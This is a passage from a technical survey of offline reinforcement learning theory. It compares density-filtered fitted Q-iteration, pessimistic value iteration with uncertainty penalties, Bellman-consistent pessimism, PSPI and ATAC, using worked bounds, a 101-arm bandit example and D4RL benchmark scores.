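Because all values in the function class are non-negative, the filtered maximum in a state is the largest value among the supported actions, or 0 if there are none. The altered process, restricted to supported actions and stopping, has the same maximum. T_ζ is therefore the ordinary Bellman optimality backup of that restricted process, and its fixed point, Q_ζ, is the optimal Q-function there. The policy π_ζ, which takes the best supported action in each state and stops where there is none, attains Q_ζ.

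In the three-state example, π_ζ goes right twice and then stops. The table compares Q_ζ with the Q-function of a weaker comparator that goes right and then left.

| State and action | Q_ζ | Q̃ of the comparator | Filtered backup of Q̃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, left | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1, right | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 2, left | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2, right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3, right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

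In the original process, going right in state 2 has the value 1.4 under every policy, not 0.5, because state 3 has only one action.

The comparator's Q-function differs from its filtered backup by 0.09 on one pair, which makes up half of the data. The residual is therefore 0.09 × √0.5 = 0.064, and the theorem multiplies it by 2C/(1 − γ)² = 4,000. Even with unlimited data and a perfect density estimate, the theorem guarantees that PQI falls short of this comparator by at most about 255. No policy earns more than 1.26 on this problem, so the bound is uninformative here. PQI in fact goes right every time and earns 1.26, while the comparator earns 0.36.

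Using π_ζ as the comparator removes the term, because Q_ζ is its own filtered backup and the residual is exactly zero. Liu and colleagues first prove the bound for policies that may stop, so it applies to π_ζ. Every other supported policy π then satisfies

J(π) ≤ J′(Ξπ) + Vε_ζ/(1 − γ) ≤ J′(π_ζ) + Vε_ζ/(1 − γ).

The first inequality bounds the value lost by projecting π to Ξπ. The second holds because Ξπ only takes supported actions or stops, and π_ζ is the best policy that does so. The PQI guarantee therefore holds against every supported policy without the residual.

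The residual is also a poor measure of the comparator's quality, although the first version of the paper describes it as roughly that. A policy that goes left in state 1 earns only 0.3 and never reaches state 2. But if it would go right in state 2, its Q-function equals Q_ζ and its residual is zero.

Without the residual, Liu and colleagues' value-iteration result is stronger than their policy-iteration result by one factor of 1/(1 − γ), although they call it slightly weaker. It also needs completeness only for the filtered maximum, while PPI needs it for the filtered backup of every policy in its class. PPI is still the better choice when the user wants to restrict which policies it may return.

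### Estimating the density

Liu and colleagues note that density-estimation errors of order 1/√n are standard for maximum-likelihood estimation, but the constant can grow very quickly with the dimension of the state. Suppose each coordinate has ten bins and there are two actions. With four coordinates there are 20,000 state-action pairs, and the leading term of the paper's finite-problem formula for ε_μ falls to 0.1 at about 14 million transitions. With eleven coordinates, reaching 0.1 takes about 300 trillion transitions. The bounds are very sensitive to ε_μ and require an error far smaller than 0.1.

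Accuracy in total variation is a stricter requirement than the proof needs. If every pair that passes the filter has a true data density of at least b/2, then a policy's density on such a pair is at most 2C times the data density, so the ε_μ term disappears from the bound and C doubles.

In a finite problem, counting log entries can establish this condition. With a log of 10,000 entries and a threshold of 50 entries, the highest Liu and colleagues tried on CartPole, the chance that any pair with a true density below b/2 passes the filter is at most about 5%. With a threshold of ten entries, the condition fails, because a pair at half the threshold passes about 3% of the time and there can be up to 2,000 such pairs. Wrongly rejecting a common pair only raises the leaving probability of policies that use it.

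The proof also assumes the filter is fixed before the regressions begin, so a user who wants the guarantee should estimate the density from a part of the log that the regressions don't use.

Counts do not help with continuous states, and which points a density threshold rejects depends on the units. Suppose logged drug doses have a density of 0.02 per milligram near 1 mg and 0.001 per milligram near 100 mg. A threshold of 0.01 then rejects the higher dose. On a natural-log scale the densities become 0.02 and 0.1, and a threshold of 0.05 rejects the lower dose. A filter on density ratios would not depend on the scale.

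### Bounded densities

To prove that bounded densities make U finite, Liu and colleagues use √U as the upper bound on the densities of the starting state, the transitions and the policy. The state density at any later step is an average of transition densities, so it is also at most √U. Multiplying it by the policy's density gives a state-action density of at most U.

The main text mentions only the starting distribution and the transitions. That is enough when there are finitely many actions, because a probability is never above 1. With continuous actions, the greedy policy that PQI returns has infinite density because it always picks the single best action, so this argument doesn't give a finite U for it.

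Even a finite U can be very large in high dimensions. Suppose the state has ten coordinates and every episode starts near the same point, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate. The starting density then peaks at about a million. Suppose a tenth of the logged states are starting states and the rest are spread out with standard deviation 1, so their density peaks at about 0.0001. To keep any of the spread-out states, b must be below that peak, which makes C at least ten billion. The actual density ratio at the starting states is only about 10. The bound is so loose because U comes from one part of the state space and b from another.

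### Completeness and the factor C

Filtering also changes what the function class must contain. If transitions are deterministic, two neighbouring states can lead to successors on opposite sides of the filter's boundary, and their backed-up values can differ by as much as γV. A class of smooth functions cannot represent that jump, even if it represents every unfiltered backup exactly. Random transitions soften the jump by averaging over many successors. The threshold b determines where the jumps fall, so a class that fits well at one value of b may fit badly at another. A table of values can represent the filtered backup at any b.

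The PQI bound grows linearly in C, while Jamieson's grows as √C, mostly because of the order of the steps in the PQI proof. Liu and colleagues change from the policy's distribution to the data distribution while working with the mean absolute error, and then take the root-mean-square. Taking the root-mean-square first puts C inside the square root.

The density-estimation error needs separate treatment. The part of a policy's probability on supported pairs that exceeds C times the true data density adds up to at most Cε_μ, and the error there is at most V. With the residual gone as well, the PQI bound becomes

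2/(1 − γ)² · { √C · [ √(208 V² L / 3n) + 2√ε′_F ] + CVε_μ } + (2γᴷ + ε_ζ) · V/(1 − γ),

where L and ε′_F are the same as in the original bound. With γ = 0.9, C = 100, L = 20, V = 1 and a million transitions, the sample-error term falls from about 745 to about 75, compared with about 40 in Jamieson's bound. The number of transitions needed for a given accuracy falls by a factor of 100.

The same change works for only part of the PPI bound. PPI chooses each new policy by an average over the logged states, and the proof bounds the mean error of that choice but not its mean square, so that part of the bound still grows in proportion to C.

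## Subtracting an uncertainty penalty: pessimistic value iteration

The density filter keeps the full estimate for a state-action pair just above the threshold, even if that estimate is unreliable, and sets the estimate for a pair just below it to zero. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) replaces this cutoff with a gradual penalty. Its method, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), subtracts from each estimate a bound on how wrong that estimate could be.

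### The algorithm

PEVI uses a log of n episodes, each with H steps, no discounting and rewards between 0 and 1. It runs one regression per step, starting from the last step. For a next-step value function V, the exact backup at step h is T_hV(s, a) = E[r + V(s′)].

1. Set the value function after the last step, V̂_{H+1}, to 0.
2. For h = H, H − 1, …, 1, fit a function g_h to the targets r + V̂_{h+1}(s′).
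3. Compute a penalty Γ_h(s, a) that bounds the distance between g_h(s, a) and T_hV̂_{h+1}(s, a).
4. Set Q̂_h(s, a) = g_h(s, a) − Γ_h(s, a), and clip the result to the possible range, from 0 to H − h + 1.
5. Let the policy π̂ take the action with the highest Q̂_h in each state, and let V̂_h(s) be that highest value.

The penalty has to be valid, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound in step 3 holds simultaneously at every state-action pair and every time step. It only has to hold for the value functions the algorithm computes. Learners that can explore often add a quantity like Γ to their estimates as a bonus for trying uncertain actions, whereas PEVI subtracts it.

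Jin and colleagues assume less about the logged data than the earlier analyses do. The rewards and next states must come from the true process, but the actions can come from any source, including a learner that changed its policy while collecting the data. They make no assumption about coverage, and poor coverage makes Γ larger.

### Why the loss is at most twice the penalty

Suppose the penalty is valid. Then g_h − Γ_h is never above the exact backup, and never more than 2Γ_h below it. Clipping preserves both facts, because the exact backup itself lies in the possible range. So at every pair

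0 ≤ T_hV̂_{h+1}(s, a) − Q̂_h(s, a) ≤ 2Γ_h(s, a).

The left-hand inequality makes the estimates lower bounds on the true values of the learned policy π̂. The proof is by backward induction from the end of the episode, where both values are 0. If V̂_{h+1} is at most the true value of π̂ from step h + 1 in every state, then its exact backup is at most the true Q-function of π̂ at step h, and Q̂_h is at most that backup. Since V̂_h(s) is the value of Q̂_h at the action π̂ takes in s, it is a lower bound too. V̂₁ at the starting state is therefore a lower bound on the policy's true return, and the user can compute this bound without running the policy.

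The right-hand inequality limits how much a comparator policy π can gain over that floor. Let a be the action that π takes in state s. The greedy value V̂_h(s) is at least Q̂_h(s, a), so

Vπ_h(s) − V̂_h(s) ≤ 2Γ_h(s, a) + E[ Vπ_{h+1}(s′) − V̂_{h+1}(s′) ].

Applying this at each step along the comparator's path adds up the penalties. The floor is no higher than J(π̂), which gives the theorem:

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 · Σ_h E over the path of π of [ Γ_h(s_h, a_h) ].

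The learned policy's path has dropped out. Overestimates on that path in the performance-difference lemma forced the classical analysis to assume all-policy coverage. Jin and colleagues call this part "spurious correlation". Each estimate may be right on average, but the learner picks its policy with the same data that produced the errors, so it tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated. In the 101-arm example, the errors of the rare actions average about 0, but the error on the action the greedy learner picks is always 0.5.

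### The 101-arm example

For a one-step problem, Rashidinejad and colleagues use a penalty from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of bounded rewards strays from its mean:

Γ(a) = √( ln(2|A|/δ) / (2N(a)) )

Here N(a) is the number of trials of action a. With 101 actions and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.07 for the good action, which has 900 trials, and 2.0 for an action with one trial. The penalty lowers the good action's estimate from 0.7 to 0.63. An action that gave reward 1 in its only trial drops to about −1, which clipping raises to 0. The learner therefore chooses the good action and has zero loss, while the theorem guarantees a loss of at most 0.14. The filter's bounds were in the hundreds or thousands on problems of a similar scale.

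The filter also solved this example, but a small change separates the two methods. If each rare action has ten trials instead of one and the threshold stays at ten entries, every rare action passes the filter. An action that pays 1 half the time has a 5.5% chance of averaging 0.8 or more over ten trials, so with a hundred such actions there is a 99.6% chance that at least one does. The filtered learner then picks it and loses 0.2. The penalty after ten trials is 0.64, so even an action that earned ten rewards in ten trials scores only 0.36. A rare action would need 31 rewards in a row to overtake the good one.

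Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the penalty unchanged. If every reward is 1 lower and the user lowers the clipping range to match, the good action scores −0.37 and a lucky rare action −2.0. The filter and the squared penalty both failed under this shift.

But pessimism can make the learner reject a better option. Suppose the 101-arm choice comes second, and at the first step the learner could instead take a reward of 0.65 and end the episode. If the log has 40,000 trials of that option, its penalty is about 0.01 and its score is 0.64. Going on to the good action is worth 0.7 but scores at most 0.63 because the log has less data on it, so the learner takes the 0.65 and gets 0.05 less than it could have.

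### Linear decision processes and the elliptical penalty

With many states, most state-action pairs appear rarely or never in the data, so a penalty based on counts is useless. Jin and colleagues analyse linear decision processes, in which pairs can share data. Such a process has a known feature vector φ(s, a) of d numbers, with length at most 1, and both the expected reward and the probability of each next state are linear in φ. The exact backup of any value function is then also linear in φ, whatever shape the penalty has given that value function, so the completeness problem does not arise.

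The regression in step 2 becomes ridge regression, which adds λ times the squared length of the weight vector to the squared error. This is regularisation of the fitted function. The solution has a closed form built on the matrix

Λ_h = Σ over the log of φφᵀ + λI,

and the penalty uses the same matrix:

Γ_h(s, a) = κ · √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ(s, a) )

The user sets the constant κ. The penalty is called elliptical because the points in feature space where the square root has a given value form an ellipse, which is longer in directions that the data cover poorly. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the square root is 1/√(N + λ), and the penalty reduces to the count-based penalty.

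Take three features, λ = 1, and a log with 900 entries for action A and 99 for action B:

| Action | Features | Entries in the log | Square-root term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 900 | 0.033 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 99 | 0.100 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0 | 0.082 |
| D | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1.000 |

Action C never occurs in the log, yet its penalty is smaller than B's because the data on A and B together cover C's features. A count-based filter would reject C at any positive threshold. The smaller penalty is justified only if the features are right, because it won't reflect any effect of C that the three features leave out.

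The ridge term keeps Λ invertible when the data miss a direction entirely, as they do for D, but a larger λ doesn't make up for the missing coverage. It makes the square-root term for D smaller, but ridge regression pulls the estimate for D to 0, and the proof has to allow for a bias of up to H√(dλ) times that term. For D the allowance is H√(dλ)/√λ = H√d at every value of λ, which is more than any policy's return. For A, raising λ from 1 to 100 makes the allowance almost ten times larger. A comparator that uses D therefore gets no useful guarantee at any λ, and a large λ weakens the guarantee for comparators that the data do cover.

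With λ = 1 and κ = c · dH · √ln(2dHn/δ), Jin and colleagues prove that the penalty is valid. If the data cover the optimal policy's features well, the loss falls as d^(3/2)H²/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. This bound does not depend on how well the data cover other parts of the process, so the log can contain many bad decisions as long as it also contains enough good ones.

The proof requires the constant c to be about 22. In the 101-arm example, with one feature per action, this would make the penalty on the good action about 290, even though rewards never exceed 1. Every estimate would clip to 0, so the learner would choose at random. Anyone who uses the elliptical penalty therefore has to set κ far below the value required by the theorem, which then no longer applies.

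### The lower bound

Jin and colleagues also prove that part of the loss is unavoidable. For any algorithm, there is a linear decision process and a log on which the expected ratio of the loss to the sum of the square-root terms along the optimal path is at least a positive constant.

The construction has a starting state with at least three actions. Each action leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step or to one that gives no reward. The first action is slightly more likely to reach the rewarding state in one version of the process, and the second action is in the other. If the log has 50 trials of each of these two actions, the two probabilities are 51.5% and 48.5%. No method can reliably tell the versions apart from so few trials, so every method chooses wrongly at least a quarter of the time in at least one version. With 11 steps, each wrong choice lowers the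 expected return by 0.31.

The result requires at least four trials of each candidate action, counts within a constant factor of each other, and a log of a few hundred episodes. The constant in the lower bound shrinks as the counts become less equal. Even with equal counts it is only about 0.0045, while the upper bound multiplies the same sum by 2κ. For three actions, 11 steps and 500 episodes, the two bounds differ by a factor of about two million. "Optimal" here means only that the loss depends on the data in the same way in both bounds. For this family, a Hoeffding penalty fitted to the problem improves the upper bound by a factor of H times the number of actions.

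A worst-case result also doesn't rule out other methods doing much better on easier problems. Rashidinejad and colleagues studied one-step problems with a single state in which the best action makes up more than half of the log. Taking the most frequent action is nearly perfect there, with an expected loss of at most about 10⁻²²² on the 101-arm example. The penalised learner's loss can shrink much more slowly on such problems, and they prove that no single penalty scale is best both there and when the best action is rarer. But with two or more states, the most frequent action may be a bad one in some states, so the loss from always choosing it may not go to zero however large the log becomes. The penalised learner's loss still goes to zero there, at close to the best possible rate.

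### Comparison with the filter

Jin and colleagues contrast PEVI with the method of Liu and colleagues, which finds the best policy within a restricted class. They write that PEVI does not restrict how far the learned policy may be from the policy that generated the data.

PEVI's theorem holds against every comparator, while the guarantee of Liu and colleagues covers only a class of supported policies, but the difference is smaller than it sounds. The supported class limits only the policies the guarantee covers, and the filtered learner can still choose any action that passes the filter, however rarely the data policy took it. PEVI's guarantee is uninformative for a comparator that spends its time where the data are missing, because the penalties there exceed any possible return. Both methods therefore compete with policies that the data support. PEVI's bound depends on how well the data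 cover each comparator, while the filter applies a single threshold to all of them.

More importantly, PEVI has no density cutoff. A threshold of 0.01 always rejects a pair with density 0.009, even though it has 9,000 entries in a log of a million. On the scale of the 101-arm example, PEVI would give that pair a penalty of 0.02. PEVI also needs no density estimate and no bound U on how far policies can concentrate.

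In exchange, PEVI requires a much stronger guarantee from the regression. Liu and colleagues need the squared error to be small only on average over the data, which regression theory normally provides, whereas PEVI needs an error bound at every pair, including pairs that aren't in the log. Such bounds are available for tables and linear models.

### Finite problems

In a table, fitting the targets means averaging them for each state-action pair, so fitted Q-iteration with a penalty is the same thing as value iteration on a model built from the log. Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse this method as VI-LCB, value iteration with lower confidence bounds. Each round computes

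Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − Γ(s, a) + γ · Σ over s′ of P̂(s′|s, a) · V(s′),

where r̂ and P̂ are averages from the log. The penalty is V_max · √(L/N(s, a)), where V_max = 1/(1 − γ) is the largest possible value and L is a logarithmic factor. The algorithm replaces a state's value only when the new one is higher, which is safe because both are lower bounds.

A short calculation shows how single-policy coverage enters. Let C⋆ be the optimal policy's coverage coefficient and d⋆ its occupancy. A pair has about nμ entries, and μ is at least d⋆/C⋆, so the average of 1/√N along the optimal path is at most

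Σ d⋆ · √( C⋆/(n d⋆) ) = √(C⋆/n) · Σ √d⋆ ≤ √(SC⋆/n).

S is the number of states. The sum in the last step has only S terms because a deterministic policy takes one action per state. The number of actions appears only inside logarithms. The filter needed a constant of 400,000 in an example with 1,000 pairs and C⋆ = 2, because one threshold had to suit every pair. This bound uses C⋆ = 2 directly.

The resulting sample size is SC⋆/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) for a loss of ε, up to constants and logarithms. This is 1/(1 − γ)² times the best possible, or 100 times at γ = 0.9. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from splitting the data so that each round gets a fresh part. The other comes from the Hoeffding penalty, which is set for the worst possible variance at every step, although the variances along a path can't all be that large.

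*Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of VI-LCB that reuses the whole log in every round and subtracts a Bernstein penalty, which is smaller when the observed next-state values vary less. This version needs the optimal number of samples at every accuracy, whereas earlier optimal methods needed a very large log before their guarantees became tight.

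Q-learning gets by without a model. It reads the log one transition at a time and moves one table entry a little towards each new target. Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a penalty from each target:

Q_h(s, a) ← (1 − η) · Q_h(s, a) + η · ( r + V_{h+1}(s′) − Γ )

On the N-th visit to a state-action pair, the step size η is (H + 1)/(H + N), and the penalty Γ is proportional to √(H³/N), up to a logarithmic factor. The step size is large enough that early targets, which relied on next-step values still near 0, end up with little weight in the estimate. One pass over the logged data is enough.

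A second version, LCB-Q-Advantage, reduces the noise. It keeps an older copy of the value function as a reference and estimates the reference's average next-step value from many transitions. It then uses each new transition only to estimate the difference between the current values and the reference, which adds little noise because the difference is small once the values settle.

| Method | Setting | Transitions for a loss of ε | Optimal for |
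|---|---|---|---|
| VI-LCB, Hoeffding penalty | Discounted | SC⋆/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) | No ε |
| VI-LCB, Bernstein penalty | Discounted | SC⋆/((1 − γ)³ε²) | Every ε |
| Pessimistic Q-learning | H steps | H⁶SC⋆/ε² | No ε |
| LCB-Q-Advantage | H steps | H⁴SC⋆/ε² + H⁵SC⋆/ε | ε up to 1/H |
| VI-LCB, Bernstein penalty | H steps | H⁴SC⋆/ε² | Every ε |

With H = 10 and ε = 0.5, the H-step rows come to 4 million, 240,000 and 40,000 times SC⋆. Shi and colleagues point out that a learner that can explore needs on the order of H⁴SA/ε² transitions in the worst case, where A is the number of actions. With a hundred actions, learning from a log with C⋆ = 2 can therefore take fewer transitions than exploring.

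The table does not show how large the constants are. Rashidinejad and colleagues set L to 2,000 times a logarithm. For 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, even a dataset that covers all 100 state-action pairs equally needs about 550 million transitions before the penalty on any pair drops below 10, the largest possible value.

### Kernels and neural networks

Jin and colleagues extend PEVI to kernel regression, which fits smooth functions without a fixed list of features. The penalty still has a closed form and grows with distance from the data. It is proportional to the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model of unknown functions.

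The guarantee depends on how rich the kernel is, and a kernel is richer when its eigenvalues fall more slowly. If the j-th eigenvalue falls exponentially in j, the bound on the loss shrinks as about 1/√n. If it falls only as j^(−p), the rate is worse. For four-dimensional inputs, p = 10 and the most favourable setting of the other constants, the bound shrinks as n^(−0.21), so halving it takes 27 times the data. At p = 5 the bound doesn't shrink. The theorem also assumes that the backup of every bounded function is smooth in the kernel's sense, which is a strong form of completeness.

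The regression targets at step h contain V̂_{h+1}, which PEVI computed from the same log. The proof for linear models handles this dependence by making the error bound hold for every value function PEVI could have produced. The penalty therefore has to grow with the number of such functions, which is another difficulty with rich function classes. For the kernel version, Jin and colleagues split the log into H parts and use a separate part for each step. This removes the dependence but leaves each regression with 1/H of the data.

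Neural networks have no closed form for Γ. A natural definition of the uncertainty at (s, a) is the largest disagreement there between two functions in the class that fit the log well. In a linear class this gives the elliptical penalty. A large network can usually change its output at an unlogged point and still fit the log, so by this definition its uncertainty is close to the full range of possible values almost everywhere. With continuous states, nearly every state the learned policy visits is unlogged. Networks do generalise in practice, but that depends on how training selects among the functions that fit, which a bound over all of them can't account for.

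The 2026 hardness result of Liu, Snyder and Wei, described in the first section, implies that the difficulty also arises with small function classes. Their class has only four functions, yet every method, including PEVI, fails on at least one problem in their family. If a valid penalty that is small along the optimal path could be computed from the log, PEVI would succeed on every problem in the family, so no such penalty exists. Completeness and single-policy coverage are enough to bound the average error, but a small pointwise bound needs more structure, such as linear transitions.

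One workaround treats the network as linear in its weights near the end of training and uses the gradient of its output with respect to the weights as the feature vector. For a network with a million weights, Λ then has 10¹² entries, so in practice users have to approximate it. Treating the network as linear is also accurate only if the weights barely move.

A substitute that takes less computation is to train several networks and penalise differences between their value estimates. However, the estimates may agree even where they are wrong. In the 101-arm example, every table fitted to the full log gives a lucky rare action a value of exactly 1, so the penalty on it is 0. Networks with different random starting weights differ more than tables do, but the amount depends on the architecture and training procedure as well as on the data.

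The 2026 posterior-sampling method of Lin, Zhang and colleagues drops the penalty on uncertain regions, so it does not need a valid Γ, but it loses the lower bound on the policy's return that a valid Γ provides.

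## Using the lowest value function consistent with the data

PEVI needs an error bound at every state-action pair, and for most function classes nobody can compute one that is both valid and small. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) applies pessimism only to each policy's value from the starting state. For each policy, the method finds every function in the class F that is consistent with the data as that policy's Q-function, and scores the policy by the lowest starting value among them.

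### The rule

Let s₀ be the starting state and Π the policy class, and recall that f(s, π) averages f over π's actions. For each policy π in Π:

1. Estimate the squared Bellman error Ê(f, π) of every f in F, which is the mean squared gap on the data between f and its backup Tπf.
2. Keep the functions with Ê(f, π) ≤ ε. This set is the policy's version space.
3. Score the policy by the lowest f(s₀, π) in the set.

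The learner returns the policy with the highest score. The tolerance ε must be large enough that each policy's set contains its true Q-function, Qπ. A policy's score then never exceeds its true value J(π).

### Estimating the Bellman error from one next state

Step 1 has a problem that fitted Q-iteration avoids by taking its targets from the previous round. Each entry logs only one next state, so the variance of the target enters the loss and can give a false function a lower loss than the true one. In 1995 Leemon Baird proposed drawing two independent next states from each state-action pair, which requires a simulator. This remedy is why the problem is called the "double-sampling problem".

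Xie and colleagues instead subtract the variance with the second regression that Antos and colleagues used in 2008:

Ê(f, π) = L(f, f, π) − min over g in F of L(g, f, π)

Here L(g, f, π) is the average of (g(s, a) − r − γf(s′, π))² over the logged data. Minimising Ê over f is a minimax problem, because subtracting the minimum of L over g is the same as adding the maximum of −L over g.

In the earlier example, state s led to x or y with equal chance, and the true function had a loss of 0.1215 against 0.1 for the false one. The best g for the true function is the true function itself, so the true function's estimated error is 0.1215 − 0.1215 = 0. The false function's targets at s are always 0.45, so the true function fits all of the false function's targets exactly. The false function's estimated error is therefore 0.1 − 0 = 0.1, which correctly ranks it behind the true function.

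The subtraction is accurate only if F contains the backup of f, a condition called Bellman completeness. Without it, bad functions can count as consistent with the data. In the two-state process from the first section, F contained only (0, 0) and the true function (0.9, 1). The function (0, 0) has a loss of 0.4, and no g in F has a lower one, so its estimated error is 0 however large the log is. The policy's score is then 0 instead of 0.9, which is a valid but useless lower bound. Jiang and Xie point out that completeness matters only for the comparator. For every other policy, F needs to contain Qπ, and a score that is too low does no harm.

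### The guarantee

Let π̃ be the comparator and π̂ the learned policy. Then

J(π̃) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π̃) − score(π̂) ≤ J(π̃) − score(π̃).

The first inequality holds because scores never exceed true values, and the second because π̂ has the highest score. Only the comparator is left. If f is the function that gives the comparator its score, a telescoping sum along the comparator's path gives

J(π̃) − score(π̃) = 1/(1 − γ) · E over dπ̃ of [Tπ̃f − f].

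Since f passed the test, its true mean squared Bellman error on the data is at most about 2ε, where the factor of 2 allows for sampling error. The comparator's coverage coefficient C carries that error over to its path, so

J(π̃) − J(π̂) ≤ √(2Cε) / (1 − γ).

For a class that contains every Qπ exactly, Xie and colleagues set ε = 139V²L/n, where V is the largest possible value and L = ln(|F||Π|/δ). With γ = 0.9, C = 100, L = 20, V = 1 and a million transitions, their bound is about 7.5, compared with about 745 for PQI and 40 for unconstrained fitted Q-iteration. All three are uninformative because no policy can lose more than 1 in this setting. Their bound falls to 0.1 at about 5.6 billion transitions, compared with 55 trillion for PQI.

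This bound grows with √C, while PQI's published bound grows in proportion to C. The corrected PQI bound also grows with √C, apart from its density-estimation term, but its C is still the filter's U/b. In this bound, C is the comparator's own coefficient, which is 1.1 instead of 100 in the 101-arm example. The data policy's coefficient is 1, so the guarantee covers the data policy if Π contains it.

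The guarantee still applies when the comparator policy sometimes visits state-action pairs outside the data. The theorem divides the comparator's occupancy into a covered part and a remainder, and the remainder adds little to the bound if the value functions consistent with the data agree there. The bound holds for every division, so the best one applies without anyone having to find it, whereas a user of the density filter commits to one division by choosing b.

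This result is consistent with the 2026 hardness theorem of Liu, Snyder and Wei because Xie and colleagues make a much stronger assumption. They require F to contain the Q-function of every policy in Π, while the class in the hardness theorem contains Q⋆ and is complete for the optimality backup. Theoretical work still uses the rule. For example, *OPRIDE* (2026) builds on it for logs in which people compare trajectories instead of recording rewards.

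### The 101-arm example

In a one-step table, Ê(f, π) is the squared distance between f and the average logged rewards, weighted by each action's share of the log. The good action has an average reward of 0.7 and a share of 0.9, so with a tolerance of 0.001 its lowest consistent value is 0.7 − √(0.001/0.9) = 0.667. A rare action with a logged reward of 1 and a share of 0.001 has a lowest consistent value of 1 − √(0.001/0.001) = 0. If Π contains only the 101 policies that each always take a single action, the learner picks the good action and has zero regret.

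That tolerance is too small for the guarantee. The true rewards differ from the log averages by 0.5 on each rare action, a squared error of 0.025 in total, so the version space excludes the true function. The failure appears once Π includes random policies. A policy that picks equally among the 50 or so lucky actions scores 0.86, because the tolerance lets each of their values fall by only 0.14, but it earns 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.025, the same policy scores 0.29 and always taking the good action scores 0.53. The highest-scoring policy is then a mixture of the two that takes lucky actions about 15% of the time and earns about 0.67, which is 0.03 below the best.

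The theorem's tolerance is too large to be useful here. For a table with 101 entries, L is at least 70 even if each entry can take only two values. The formula then gives a tolerance above 9, so every function passes.

### Coverage measured through the function class

The C in this guarantee can be the function-class coefficient from the section on unconstrained fitted Q-iteration, which is the largest ratio, over functions in F, of the mean squared Bellman error under the policy to that under the data. It needs to be small only for the comparator policy. In the previous section's feature example, action C never occurs in the log, so its density ratio is infinite, but its function-class coefficient is about 6.9.

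Only the average error along a policy's path matters for scoring it, so positive and negative errors can cancel. Jiang and Xie describe a smaller coefficient that squares the average error in the numerator, rather than averaging the squared errors. A policy that picks A or B with equal probability has a coefficient of about 5 under the first definition and 2.8 under this one.

In linear classes, the method also needs about d times fewer samples than PEVI, where d is the number of features, if there are few actions. PEVI subtracts a penalty that is not linear in the features, so its proof has to cover a larger set of value functions. The first published proof of this advantage had a mistake, which Xie and colleagues corrected by restricting the policies to softmax form. *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill, also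 keeps the values linear. It shifts the regression weights within an ellipse set by the data, using a convex program to find the shift that gives the lowest value at the starting state.

### PSPI: a version that can run

Scoring every policy in a large class takes too much computation. Pessimistic soft policy iteration (PSPI), also from Xie and colleagues, improves one policy step by step. It starts with π₁ choosing uniformly and repeats two steps for K rounds:

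1. Find the fₖ in F that minimises f(s₀, πₖ) + λ · Ê(f, πₖ).
2. Set πₖ₊₁(a|s) proportional to πₖ(a|s) · exp(η · fₖ(s, a)).

The output policy picks one of the K policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it throughout. The algorithm is oracle-efficient, meaning it is fast given a solver for step 1, which is a convex quadratic problem for linear classes.

Step 1 turns the constraint Ê ≤ ε into a regulariser on the fitted function, as in a Lagrangian. Jiang and Xie note that it is not a true Lagrangian, because λ stays fixed, so the method needs its own analysis. In the 101-arm example, the minimiser is

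f(a) = average reward of a − π(a) / (2λμ(a)),

cut off at 0. The deduction is the policy's density ratio divided by 2λ. With λ = 4, it is 0.14 for always taking the good action and 125 for always taking a rare one.

The softmax step is necessary because the critic, the function from step 1, changes with the current policy. A greedy learner would switch to a lucky rare action, whose value would then drop to 0 while the other lucky actions went back to 1. It would keep switching among the lucky actions and never choose the good action. The softmax policy depends on the sum of all past critics, so it changes gradually instead of switching to whichever action has the highest value under the latest critic.

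The performance-difference lemma explains why this works. Pessimism removes the overestimates on the learned policy's path, and single-policy coverage bounds the underestimates on the comparator's path. The remaining term is the amount by which the comparator beats πₖ according to fₖ. Averaged over K rounds, this is at most V√(ln|A|/(2K)) in every state, whatever functions the critic produces, and the lemma multiplies it by 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, V = 10 and 101 actions, reducing this part of the loss to 1 takes about 23,000 rounds, and the learner has to store the function from every round.

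The statistical guarantee is also weaker. More rounds enlarge the set of policies PSPI can produce, and the error bound has to cover them all. With the best number of rounds, the loss falls as n^(−1/5).

### ATAC: pessimism relative to the data policy

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed what the critic minimises. In ATAC, the critic chooses f to minimise

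E over μ of [f(s, π) − f(s, a)] + β · Ê(f, π),

and the policy, or actor, maximises the first term. This term estimates the policy's advantage over the data policy. By the performance-difference lemma, at f = Qπ it equals (1 − γ) times the true advantage. The critic's minimum cannot be higher, because Qπ has no Bellman error. For the data policy itself, the term is 0 whatever f is. The best policy therefore scores at least 0 and is at least as good as the data policy, for any β ≥ 0. Cheng and colleagues call this robust policy improvement. It requires Π to contain the data policy, and with finite data it holds up to a sampling error that grows with β.

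When β = 0 in the 101-arm example, ATAC's critic gives 0 to every action that the policy takes more often than the data policy and 1 to every action it takes less often. Any departure from the data policy scores below 0, so ATAC imitates the data and earns 0.68. By contrast, PSPI with λ = 0 values everything at 0, so it has no basis for choosing.

The deep version trains neural networks with an actor step size 1,000 times smaller than the critic's. In place of Ê, it averages two losses, one with the current critic on both sides and one with a delayed copy in the target. Cheng and colleagues also built a deep version of PSPI from the same code, its first empirical test. These are median D4RL scores over ten seeds:

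| Log | Data policy | PSPI | ATAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 40.6 | 36.8 | 53.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.2 | 94.8 | 85.6 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
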